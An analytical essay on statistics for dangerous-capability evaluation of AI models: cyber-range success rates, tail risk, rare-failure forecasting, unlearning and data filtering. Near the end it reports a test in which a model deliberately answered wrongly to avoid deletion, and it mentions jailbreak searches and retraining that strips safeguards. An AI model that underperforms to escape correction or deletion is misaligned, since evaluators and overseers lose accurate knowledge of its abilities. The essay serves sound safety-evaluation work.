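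If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 tries, putting p = 0.3 into the pass@k formula gives a pass@5 of 83%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. The better method calculates the share of all possible groups of five tries, drawn from the ten, that contain at least one success, which here is 92%. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that an unbiased estimate requires at least k tries, so ten tries can't give an unbiased estimate of success over a hundred. With a true success rate of 3%, ten tries would contain no success 74% of the time.

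### When retrying doesn't help

The formula can badly overstate the danger if success rates differ between tasks. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) points out that a benchmark's pass@k is an average of separate curves for each task. If a model always breaks into 3 networks out of 100 and never into the others, its average is 3%, even after a hundred tries at each network. If it has a 6% chance per try against half of them and no chance against the rest, its average on one try is also 3%, but a hundred tries will get it into about half. Testers therefore need to publish success rates for each task.

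An attacker also has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Running an exploit shows at once whether it works, but somebody with a hundred different instructions for growing a virus would have to test them in a laboratory, and each test would take materials and weeks of work. For that person, the chance that the first or second answer is right matters far more than pass@100, the chance that at least one of a hundred answers is right.

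Failed attempts can also expose the attacker. Suppose each failure gives defenders a 10% chance of noticing the attacker and shutting them out permanently. An attacker with a 3% chance of success per try would then get in only 24% of the time, even with unlimited tries.

When nobody is watching, the main limit on repeated attempts is cost, which can be very low. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those rates, a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500 with Opus and $119 with V4-Pro, though the lower price only helps if the model has some chance of success.

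Safeguards have the opposite problem, because they have to work every time. A filter that stops 99% of harmful requests has only a 37% chance of stopping a hundred independent ones in a row. Google DeepMind applies a similar standard to ordinary questions in Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy ones right every time. The best model scored 92.4%, according to *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026).

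### Completed attacks and average progress

AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, show how much averages and completions can differ. One range, The Last Ones, is the 32-step attack on a company network discussed earlier. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for two Anthropic models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, reports a joint evaluation with AISI of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

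| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Attacks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, as first tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 have almost the same average performance, but only Kimi K3 took over the whole network. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker with 20 tries would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

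However, one success in ten tries is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for Kimi K3's success rate is about 0.3% to 45%, so its chance of at least one success in 100 tries could be anywhere from about 22% to almost 100%. A model with a true success rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row 35% of the time, so Opus 4.6 may have been just as capable of finishing.

AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved further into training. AISI reports that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's Cyber index scores these ranges by the average number of steps. Epoch AI could not include the Cooling Tower result because AISI had not published an average.

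Leaving it out kept the index consistent, but the first completed attack on simulated industrial equipment then had no effect on the score. The completions still set a minimum for the average. The range has seven steps, so three complete runs out of ten guarantee an average of at least 2.1 steps. In the earlier tests described in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4. Testers could avoid the problem by always publishing both the average and the number of completions.

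Completion rates stop distinguishing between models once they nearly always succeed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security and no planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The two Astra models still differ in speed and cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

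The "five hours" in that headline comes from the fastest of the 12 runs. That run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The fastest run is useful to defenders estimating how quickly they might have to react, but the median is more useful to an attacker planning a budget. The fastest time also tends to get shorter as testers repeat the test more often.

These results come from networks without active defenders. In The Last Ones, nobody responds to the attack and triggering an alert carries no penalty. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team, and that a configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The completion rates are good evidence of capability, but they don't measure how often a detected intruder would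 get a second try.

### Long attempts or many attempts

A model's success rate also depends on how many *tokens* (words or pieces of words) it may process in each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a curve of results at different token budgets instead of a single score. An attacker can use the same total number of tokens on one long attempt, in which the model can explore and correct its mistakes, or on many short ones.

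Whether many short attempts or one long attempt is better depends on the task. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so fifty attempts of 2 million tokens each would all have failed, while one attempt of 100 million might have worked. Best-of-k scoring with such short attempts would have shown no danger, however large k was.

For easier tasks, many short attempts can be better than one long one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. Those 50 million tokens are also enough for 25 short attempts, and if these were independent, at least one would succeed 72% of the time. However, the average success rate would also be 5% if the model always solved a few easy tasks and never solved the rest. The short attempts would then still solve only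 5% of the tasks, while the long one might solve 30%.

In that study, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only when AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit understates progress as well as ability. Extra tokens made little difference on tests where models can't easily check their own work, such as one on health care.

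Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, suggests measuring the *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success is useful for a threat model because it is roughly what a sensible attacker would pay.

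### The best result over many tasks

An attacker who needs a way into only one of a hundred products can succeed even if a model fails on the other 99. In such cases, the model's best result is a better measure of the danger than its average. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware, where the model left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. A low average score on those challenges would be accurate, but it would not reflect that the model also found and exploited several *zero-days*, flaws that the makers of the software did not know about, some of them in widely used programs and mobile systems.

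The highest score is sensitive to measurement error, though. If a model's true score is 40 on every task, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest measured score will be about 49 on average with 20 tasks and nearly 53 with 100. The model would seem to have a special talent that grows as testers add tasks. The average over 20 tasks would typically be wrong by only about one point.

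Testers can remove most of this illusion by rerunning the task with the highest score and reporting only the new result. They should also compare highest scores only between models that took the same tests. Neither precaution helps if the highest score depends on which tasks happened to be included. In the smart contract tests described earlier, the total for recent victims would have been far lower without a single contract.

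### The worst outcomes

Success rates and maxima describe what a model can do, but the damage from a success can also vary enormously. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which finance also calls expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases. *Approximate Value Iteration for Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes* (2017) defines it as

CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_τ dτ, with τ running from α to 1

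VaR_τ, the *value at risk*, is the smallest amount for which the probability of losing no more than that amount is at least τ. With α = 0.99, CVaR is the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes.

| | Certain loss of 1 | 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 |
| Value at risk, 99% | 1 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 100 |
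| Average over the worst 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

In the right-hand column, a tenth of the worst 1% of cases lose 1,000 and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss across that 1% is 100. Value at risk makes the gamble look perfectly safe because it leaves out everything beyond the 99% mark.

Evaluators could base risk weights on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes, instead of expected harm. Suppose better persuasion brought a certain loss of 1 and better virology brought a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. The two skills would have equal weight by expected harm, but virology would have a hundred times the weight of persuasion by CVaR over the worst 1% of outcomes.

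CVaR can add little to expected harm when a threat model contains only catastrophes. If all harmful outcomes together have a probability below 1%, the average over the worst 1% is 100 times the expected harm, so both measures rank the skills in the same order. For example, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000 and a 0.01% chance of losing 10,000 both give 100. To treat the larger disaster as worse, an evaluator has to use a smaller tail, such as the worst 0.01%, where the averages are 1,000 and 10,000. The choice of tail is a value judgement, and it can change the weights as much as any data.

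CVaR also takes far more data to estimate. *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) states that estimating the average over the worst 1% to a given relative accuracy takes at least 100 times as many samples as estimating the mean. According to *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024), the most optimistic error estimates hold only if extreme losses are very unlikely, as they are under a bell curve. Extreme losses from disasters are usually more likely than a bell curve would predict.

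If a causal model simulates 1,000 years, there is a 37% chance that none of them will contain an event with a 0.1% annual probability. Running more simulations solves that problem but adds no information about the tail, because that information comes from the ranges that experts supplied. If those ranges are too narrow, the error will be larger in CVaR than in the mean.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

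Tests of a model's behavior can also miss rare failures, because developers may try a few thousand requests before release and users may then send billions. If each request has a one in a million chance of producing dangerous instructions, a million requests have a 63% chance of producing them at least once, but a test of a thousand requests would almost certainly produce none.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, presents a method for predicting such failures from small tests. The method measures each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This probability is often small but above zero even when every sampled answer is a refusal. The method then uses the highest probabilities in the test to estimate the highest among many more requests.

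In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in requests shrinks the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase shrinks it by another third, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest of 100,000 requests should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 tries, although nobody has seen such a request yet. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten highest values in the test, using a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima.

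They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests.

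This forecasting method is useful as a warning system but too rough to set an exact threshold. Because the forecast relies on ten values, it is sensitive to which requests happened to be in the test. The study also assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones, but attackers change their approach when something fails. Its largest forecasts went about three orders of magnitude beyond the test, still far short of billions of requests.

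Repeated sampling matters just as much for a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so a test with one answer per request would miss the difference in how safe the two models are when a user repeats a request many times.

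Producing millions of answers takes a lot of computing, so Angell and colleagues made harmful answers more common. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and corrected for the change. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as a hundredth of an answer. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. But harmless rewording of a request sometimes changed the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

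*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) extends these methods by training a model so that forecasts of its worst failures become more accurate. It allows a change on a task only if the change would also lower the risk on that task. Without this restriction, training could make the forecasts accurate by making the model worse. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of real use still lose precision when a behaviour is rare enough.

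These studies mostly concern propensities, such as giving in to a harmful request. Rare successes at difficult tasks are harder to forecast because each attempt may take hours. AISI still lists how to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones as an open question.

### Choosing a measure for each threat

Averages have two strong advantages. First, they need few runs. Estimating a success rate with a standard error of 30% of its value takes 11 runs if the rate is 50%, but about 360 if it is 3%. At $85 a run, testing one model on one task would cost roughly $900 at the 50% rate and $31,000 at the 3% rate. Second, averages can show progress before any model completes a task. On The Last Ones, the average number of steps completed within 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 before any model had finished the attack.

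Testers can get some of both by dividing an attack into stages. If an attack has three equally long stages and the model passes each 30% of the time, it completes the whole attack 2.7% of the time. Testing each stage separately and multiplying the pass rates takes about a fifth as much computing as running whole attacks, for the same accuracy. However, the testers' starting point for a later stage may differ from the position the model would have reached by itself. According to Thesis9, the next version of Zero Energy will have separate tests for breaking in from outside and for continuing from an existing foothold.

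| Threat | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| A novice follows a model's laboratory advice | Success on the first try or two |
| Criminals retry against a network that nobody watches | Pass@k and cost per success |
| An intruder faces an active security team | Chance of success before detection |
| A group needs one flaw in any widely used product | Best result over many tasks, confirmed by a second test |
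| One harmful answer among billions is enough | Forecast chance of at least one failure |
| A government sets a limit on very large losses | CVaR, with the size of the tail stated |
| Fraudsters send millions of messages | Average success rate times the number of messages |

For fraud, the average is the right measure of danger, not just a convenient substitute. If 3% of 10,000 messages succeed, there will be about 300 victims, whether the model is equally persuasive with everyone or fools a few kinds of people every time.

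## Tasks that serve both harm and benefit

Finding a flaw in a web server is the first step of both an attack and a repair. A danger score and a usefulness score may therefore both weight flaw-finding heavily, and a model's danger score could rise because the model had become better at protecting people. Such tasks are *dual use*, meaning that people can use the same ability for benefit or harm.

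### Skill, knowledge and training

Harmful and useful tasks may need the same skill. Attackers and defenders both search code for flaws, and the search is the same work for each, so a developer can't remove a model's ability to do it for attackers and keep it for defenders. Their work differs only after they find a flaw, when defenders write a repair and attackers write an exploit. Even then, defenders sometimes write exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

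Different tasks can also draw on the same knowledge. Virologists reconstruct viruses in the laboratory to study them and develop vaccines, and the same methods could recreate a dangerous pathogen. A developer can try to remove this knowledge from a model, but vaccine researchers then can't get it from the model either.

Sometimes the harmful and beneficial tasks have less in common, but training for one improves the other. Training a model on long programming jobs may make it better at writing exploits, even if its developer didn't intend it. This link should be the easiest to weaken, because the developer can leave out the most dangerous training material and keep the rest.

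### Gross and net weights

A *gross weight* counts only the catastrophic harm that people would cause with a better skill, while a *net weight* also subtracts the catastrophic harm that others would prevent with it. The risk weight defined earlier is a net weight, because expected harm falls when defenders stop an attack.

Suppose that one more point on a flaw-finding test has these effects, in millions of dollars of expected catastrophic damage a year:

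| | Anyone can use the model | Only vetted defenders can |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that attackers add (gross weight) | 50 | 2 |
| Damage that defenders prevent | 40 | 30 |
| Net weight | 10 | −28 |

The net weight changes sign with the group of users, although the skill is the same. (Attackers still add a little in the second column because some of them steal the model or get past the vetting.)

A net weight near zero doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is or how much access matters. If both estimates in the first column could be 30% too high or too low, the net weight could be anywhere from −17 to 37. Flaw-finding and formatting slides both have net weights near zero, but the decision about access to flaw-finding is worth tens of millions of dollars a year, while nobody needs to control who can format slides.

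The weight also depends on timing, because attackers can use a flaw on the day a model finds it, while a repair protects nobody until the software's owners install it. A new model's ability to find flaws could therefore have a positive net weight for the first few months and a negative one later.

Net weights should guide decisions about whether to release a model, as long as they refer to a stated group of users. Gross weights are better for deciding which skills to test and guard most carefully, because they show how much harm would follow if the benefits did not occur. Evaluators should publish both. Ordinary benefits such as faster office work matter to a release decision, but neither weight should include them. Subtracting them from a danger score would make a very useful model look safe even if it could help someone start a pandemic.

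### Models that are good at only one side

Scores on useful and harmful tasks can differ a good deal even when the tasks are closely related. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 others on two tests from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the first, a model divides a DNA sequence into pieces that a laboratory could order and join. Honest researchers need this skill, but somebody rebuilding a pathogen would need it too. In the second, the model disguises a dangerous sequence from the software that screens DNA orders, which has hardly any honest use beyond testing that software.

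The model Inkling 1T tied for first place on the first test with a perfect score, but came tenth on the second with 31.2%. Kimi K3 led the second test with 46.2%. The rankings are rough because each test used only ten sequences and the two were graded differently. They still suggest that an evaluator should score the two tasks separately and set the second task's net weight nearly equal to its gross weight.

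Kimi K3 had its own weakness in hacking. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, found that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks. But TechInformed reports that K3 never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks involving Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the most capable models in the comparison did so in 20 on average.

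The Decoder connects K3's results with an allegation by the US science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot trained K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. A model trained this way would mainly learn the skills shown in those outputs, and Fable's safeguards would have kept much of the hacking out of them. This could explain K3's weakness at hacking, but it is a guess that rests on an allegation.

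### WMDP and unlearning

The best-known attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from AI models is in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is the test on which Ren and colleagues found that scores rise closely with general capability. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

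Academics and consultants began with threat models. For cyberattacks, they wrote questions about four stages: gathering information on a target, finding a flaw and building an exploit, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. They focused on the second stage because it is often the hardest and can take skilled people years, while anyone can reuse a finished exploit. For biology, they followed the path from choosing a pathogen to building and testing it.

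Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, components and closely related topics, because publishing real weapons knowledge would have helped attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and two more looked for sensitive content in each biology and chemistry question. The questions mostly cover offensive knowledge, which in effect selects topics with a high net weight, because removing defensive knowledge from a model, such as biosafety rules, would hurt legitimate users.

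Like the tests of necessary skills discussed earlier, WMDP is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. Li and colleagues point out that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

The second purpose of WMDP was to test *unlearning*, which is further training that makes a model lose knowledge it already has. Li and colleagues developed a method called CUT. They first recorded a model's internal activity when a prompt called it a novice at a topic, such as bioterrorism, and again when the prompt called it an expert. The difference between the two gave a direction from expert to novice. They then trained the model to reduce a combined penalty:

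L = L_forget + α × L_retain

- L_forget is large if the model's activity on hazardous text is far from that of a novice.
- L_retain is large if its activity on ordinary text has changed.
- α sets how strongly the training protects ordinary knowledge.

The table shows results for two open models. Guessing would score 25% on every test. MMLU is a broad exam covering dozens of subjects.

| | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
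|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

Unlearning removed about nine tenths of Zephyr-7B's above-chance accuracy on hazardous biology questions and lowered its MMLU score by only 1.5 points. But the MMLU average obscures larger losses in some subjects. Scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those in college biology and computer science held up. The losses most affect the people with the best reasons to use this knowledge, such as vaccine researchers and network defenders.

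Li and colleagues did not try to make models unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure whether the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. Their judgement about net weight seems reasonable, though they gave no numbers for it.

They also attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with an automated search for jailbreaks. The search jailbroke the original model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced only gibberish after 2,500. The test was small, with one question from each subject, and it didn't cover retraining the model.

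### Filtering the training data

Retraining turned out to be the main weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Deep Ignorance* that people can consistently undo existing protections with at most a few hundred steps of further training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried to keep the knowledge out from the start by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on filtered text.

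Their filter first checked each document for words on a blocklist. About 92% of documents had fewer than two of these words and passed at once. The strictest version discarded all the others. A milder version used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

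The filtered models did poorly on WMDP biology and showed no loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best protections added after training withstood. This is the strongest evidence so far that a developer can separate dangerous knowledge from general ability, at least in small models. The unfiltered model got only about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so the filter had less to remove than it would in a leading model.

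The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes facts but leaves the ability to reason about them, and a more capable model will do more with what it finds. O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining filtering with other protections, although none of the defences they tested stopped an attacker who used both retraining and search.

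O'Brien and colleagues also took their filter's blocklist from the papers that Li and colleagues had used to write WMDP's biology questions. The filter was therefore well suited to remove what WMDP measures, and a low score is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge on other topics. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish and used them to check whether unlearning went beyond the public test. Filtered models need a similar check with questions from a different source.

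### Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with far more trial-and-error training across hundreds of fields. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during this training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the exercises, removed both, and kept ordinary programming.

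Moonshot measured the effect using its own test, which covers recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model got the source code, the program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores of the other two models.

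| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Allowing three attempts may make the effect look smaller than it was. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from 54% to 43%.

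Even the drop from 90.5% to 81% is uncertain. All four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (7, 19, 17 and 18), so the test may have had as few as 21 tasks. In that case, the model solved two fewer tasks after the cuts, which could easily be chance, and the released model solved one fewer than DeepSeek's.

The effect was probably small partly because Moonshot filtered late. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which had already learned from unfiltered text, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained their models from scratch. Hacking also depends more on skill than a biology quiz does. A model that understands how a program handles memory can work out an exploit without having read about one, and Moonshot could not remove that understanding without damaging the programming ability it wanted to sell.

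General coding scores would not have revealed the jump in hacking ability. On Moonshot's own test of long programming jobs, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, compared with just under 56% for K3. The coding and exploit tests use different scales, but few readers would guess from a 5-point gain that the share of exploit tasks solved had more than doubled.

On net weight, Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The first point is fair, since those teams may not be able to afford or access the best closed models. But attackers can download the model too, and Moonshot doesn't estimate how much it would help either group.

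### Beam's low chemistry score

Beam scored 62.4% on the 408 chemistry questions in WMDP, near the bottom of a field that ranged from 58.6% to 78.2%. There is no good reason to credit this low score to filtering of dangerous chemistry. Reflection AI did filter Beam's training data, but the steps it describes removed duplicates, personal data and material unsuitable for the workplace. It plans to add filters for particular harms in future.

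Beam also came first on a test of laboratory work with human pathogens, with 61%. The top five models were within one point of each other on 100 questions, so first place means little, but Beam was no weaker than its rivals. A low score in one dangerous subject is therefore poor evidence about another, even within the same model. Measuring what filtering achieved requires comparing results with and without the filter, as Moonshot did.

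### One model with two levels of access

Anthropic instead leaves the ability in place and restricts who can use it. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and organisations that work in these fields can apply for Mythos. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement in 2024, with an unlearned model for the public and the full model for approved users.

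A capability test that switches off the safeguards should give Fable and Mythos the same score, but that would not make them equally dangerous. Their gross and net weights differ because they have different users, as in the table with the two groups. When CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American models, for example, it tested the closed American models with their safeguards off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. K3 was weaker in the test, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and its users can run it on their own computers.

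Separating users works only if the developer keeps control of the model. It can't help a company like Moonshot, which gives its models away, and it fails if somebody steals the model or finds a reliable jailbreak. It also excludes people with good reasons to use the model who don't belong to an approved organisation, such as a volunteer who maintains a small piece of widely used software.

Refusals can be a crude way to separate users. SecureBio tests whether models refuse dangerous biology requests from the general public. Beam refused 62.9% of the requests related to catastrophic harm and 67.3% of those about legitimate research that someone could exploit. Under the test's rules, it should have refused every request in both groups, but someone using a gross weight would want the first figure to be much higher than the second. Beam answered 97.2% of harmless biology questions, so its refusals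 mainly hindered researchers in sensitive fields.

### What negative weights would reward

A risk score may also change what developers build. The formula that Haupt and colleagues derive for a benchmark designer, which appeared earlier for a single task, becomes this for several tasks:

v* = (M + rΣ)⁻¹ M w

- v* is the list of weights that the designer should announce.
- w is the list of social values, one for each task. A harmful task has a negative value.
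- M is a table of how easily the tasks improve. The entry for a pair of tasks, their *coupling*, is large if the same work improves both.
- Σ is a table of the noise in the scores.
- r is the laboratory's aversion to risk.
- The exponent ⁻¹ stands for the inverse of the table, which plays the part of division.

A laboratory works on each kind of improvement until a further gain in its overall score is no longer worth the cost. If the designer announces weights v, the resulting changes in performance are Mv.

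Suppose there is no noise, so the best weights to announce are the social values. A useful task has a value of 1 and a harmful one has a value of −1. Each improves by one unit per unit of weight, and the coupling between them is 0.9. The useful task then improves by 1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0.1, compared with 1 if there were no coupling.

| Weight on useful task | Weight on harmful task | Coupling | Change in useful skill | Change in harmful skill |
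|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

With a coupling of 0.9, a laboratory that takes the danger score seriously gives up nine tenths of its useful progress. If the designer ignores the danger, as in the last row, the laboratory makes full progress on the useful task and almost as much on the harmful one. By the values assumed here, society then gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the cost of the laboratory's effort, calculated from the formula, is 0.5.

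The fourth row shows how much the choice between gross and net weights matters. If defenders' use of the harmful skill offsets four fifths of the damage, the net weight is −0.2, and the laboratory should do most of the work. A designer who used the gross weight of −1 would prevent a lot of useful progress for little benefit.

If better filters lowered the coupling from 0.9 to 0.5, useful progress under the same weights would be five times as large, and the harmful skill would fall further. This is a good reason to fund research on filtering and unlearning, and to credit developers who publish results like Moonshot's.

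The formula assumes that laboratories care only about the score and report it honestly. Haupt and colleagues cite research showing that laboratories disclose results selectively, train on test questions, and let models underperform on purpose. They compare this to teaching to the test in schools and to the distortion of police statistics. A negative weight makes deliberate underperformance much more tempting, because a laboratory loses less by training a model to fail a hacking test than by giving up programming ability.

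### Publishing the scores

Published danger scores might deter developers, but there is little evidence that they do. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability without pressure from a public index. It says it aims not to push open models beyond what closed models can already do. Because that standard is relative, each new closed model allows the next open one to be more dangerous, even if each release looks harmless compared with the last. An absolute score would at least make the increase visible.

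Some customers may see a high danger score as a recommendation. Security companies and criminals both want the model that writes the best exploits. Criminals can see in Moonshot's own figures that DeepSeek's free model did slightly better than K3.1 Pro, but this probably helps them only a little, since they can download several models and try them.

More detailed weights could help attackers more, because they show which steps of an attack are hardest and which skills are worth acquiring. Reflection AI faced this problem when it asked 20 novices to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. A group of experts wrote a grading scheme with 14 weighted points, and one expert graded the plans with it. The group left out several key points so that the scheme would not help anyone build a weapon. A plan could therefore score well and still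 lack something essential, so the scores may overstate how close a novice came to a complete plan.

Testers could detect deliberate underperformance by retraining every model that gets a suspiciously low score and reporting how quickly the score recovers. If a developer has merely trained a model to fail, the skill is still there, and a short period of retraining on relevant text should bring it back. If the developer has kept the knowledge out of the model, recovery should be slow, as it was for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. Retraining a closed model requires the developer's cooperation.

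A model may also underperform without its developer's knowledge. Reflection AI ran a test in which models learned that showing advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion. One of them, Beam, gave wrong answers often enough to measure, and a second model monitoring it detected this with high accuracy. That is reassuring about Beam, but detection depends on the model revealing its intentions in what it writes.

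Secrecy also has drawbacks. Li and colleagues created WMDP partly because private tests kept outside researchers from studying dangerous capabilities or improving the methods for removing them. Private tests also tend to cover only a few routes to harm. A sensible compromise is to publish the gross and net weights of each broad domain, with the assumptions about users and defences. Independent testers can keep the questions and the weights of individual steps confidential.

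Developers should also publish scores with and without their safeguards, as Maier suggests after praising Moonshot's comparison. Outsiders can download K3.1 Pro and test its hacking ability, but they can't repeat the full comparison because only Moonshot has the version it trained without the cuts.
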